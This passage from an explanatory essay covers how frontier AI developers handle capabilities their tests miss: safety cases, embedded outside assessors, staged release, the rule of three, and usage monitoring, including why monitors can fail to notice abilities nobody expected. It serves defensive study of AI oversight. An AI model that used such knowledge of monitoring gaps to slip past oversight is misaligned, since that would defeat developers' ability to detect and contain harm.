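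OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an aspiration. The company doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Aircraft engineers have a long record of how parts fail, but AI developers have no such record for abilities that have never appeared before.

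Independent reviewers can test the assumptions more credibly than the company that wants to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began giving four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, access to a secure environment on its premises in November 2026. They are assessing its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They have much deeper access than most outside evaluators, but OpenAI chose the organisations and the arrangement.

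### Planning for missed abilities

A developer can also assume that its tests will miss something and try to limit the harm. It can release a model to a small group first, watch how they use it and expand access gradually. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls the elicitation gap the best argument for restricting access, because limiting who can use a model is a rational precaution when its developer cannot tell what others will get from it.

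Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of a danger it had already found. In November 2026 it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, says the company confines models to isolated environments during research, monitors them closely when staff begin to use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them to the public.

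Releasing a model gradually limits how bad a surprise can be but doesn't prevent one, as the rule of three illustrates. If users make *n* attempts in the first stage and monitoring finds no harmful successes, the success rate is probably below 3/*n*. A next stage with ten times as many attempts could still produce up to about 30 harmful successes, while one with twice as many could produce up to about six.

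This calculation assumes that the early users resemble the later ones and that the monitors notice every success, and neither is likely to be entirely true. Selected partners have less reason to try to cause harm than the general public, and they may never send a prompt that reveals the ability. Monitors usually look for known dangers, so they may overlook an ability nobody expected. For instance, a request to name the author of a text looks like an ordinary question. An early release to a small group could easily have missed the ability to identify authors if the group included no well-known writers.

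Monitoring can still give some warning before a known danger becomes common. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among users' queries during deployment, then forecasting how much longer the model can stay deployed at low risk. This would also make unrealistic test queries less of a problem, since the data would come from real users.

OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra has a compute overhead of about 20%, though, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic has also updated its safeguards to cover new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, according to its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*. A developer can update safeguards quickly if users reach the model through the developer's servers.

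Safety margins are better suited to an identified danger that could do irreversible harm the first time someone succeeds, because monitoring would detect it too late. Gradual release and monitoring offer more protection against an ability that nobody has thought of, because there is no threshold from which to measure a margin.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer use most of the second approach, because it cannot monitor other people's copies or add safeguards to them. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore recommends that developers do their elicitation testing before publishing weights, and that all developers report their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. The safety margin for open weights also has to last much longer, since it must cover every improvement in elicitation for as long as people use the model.
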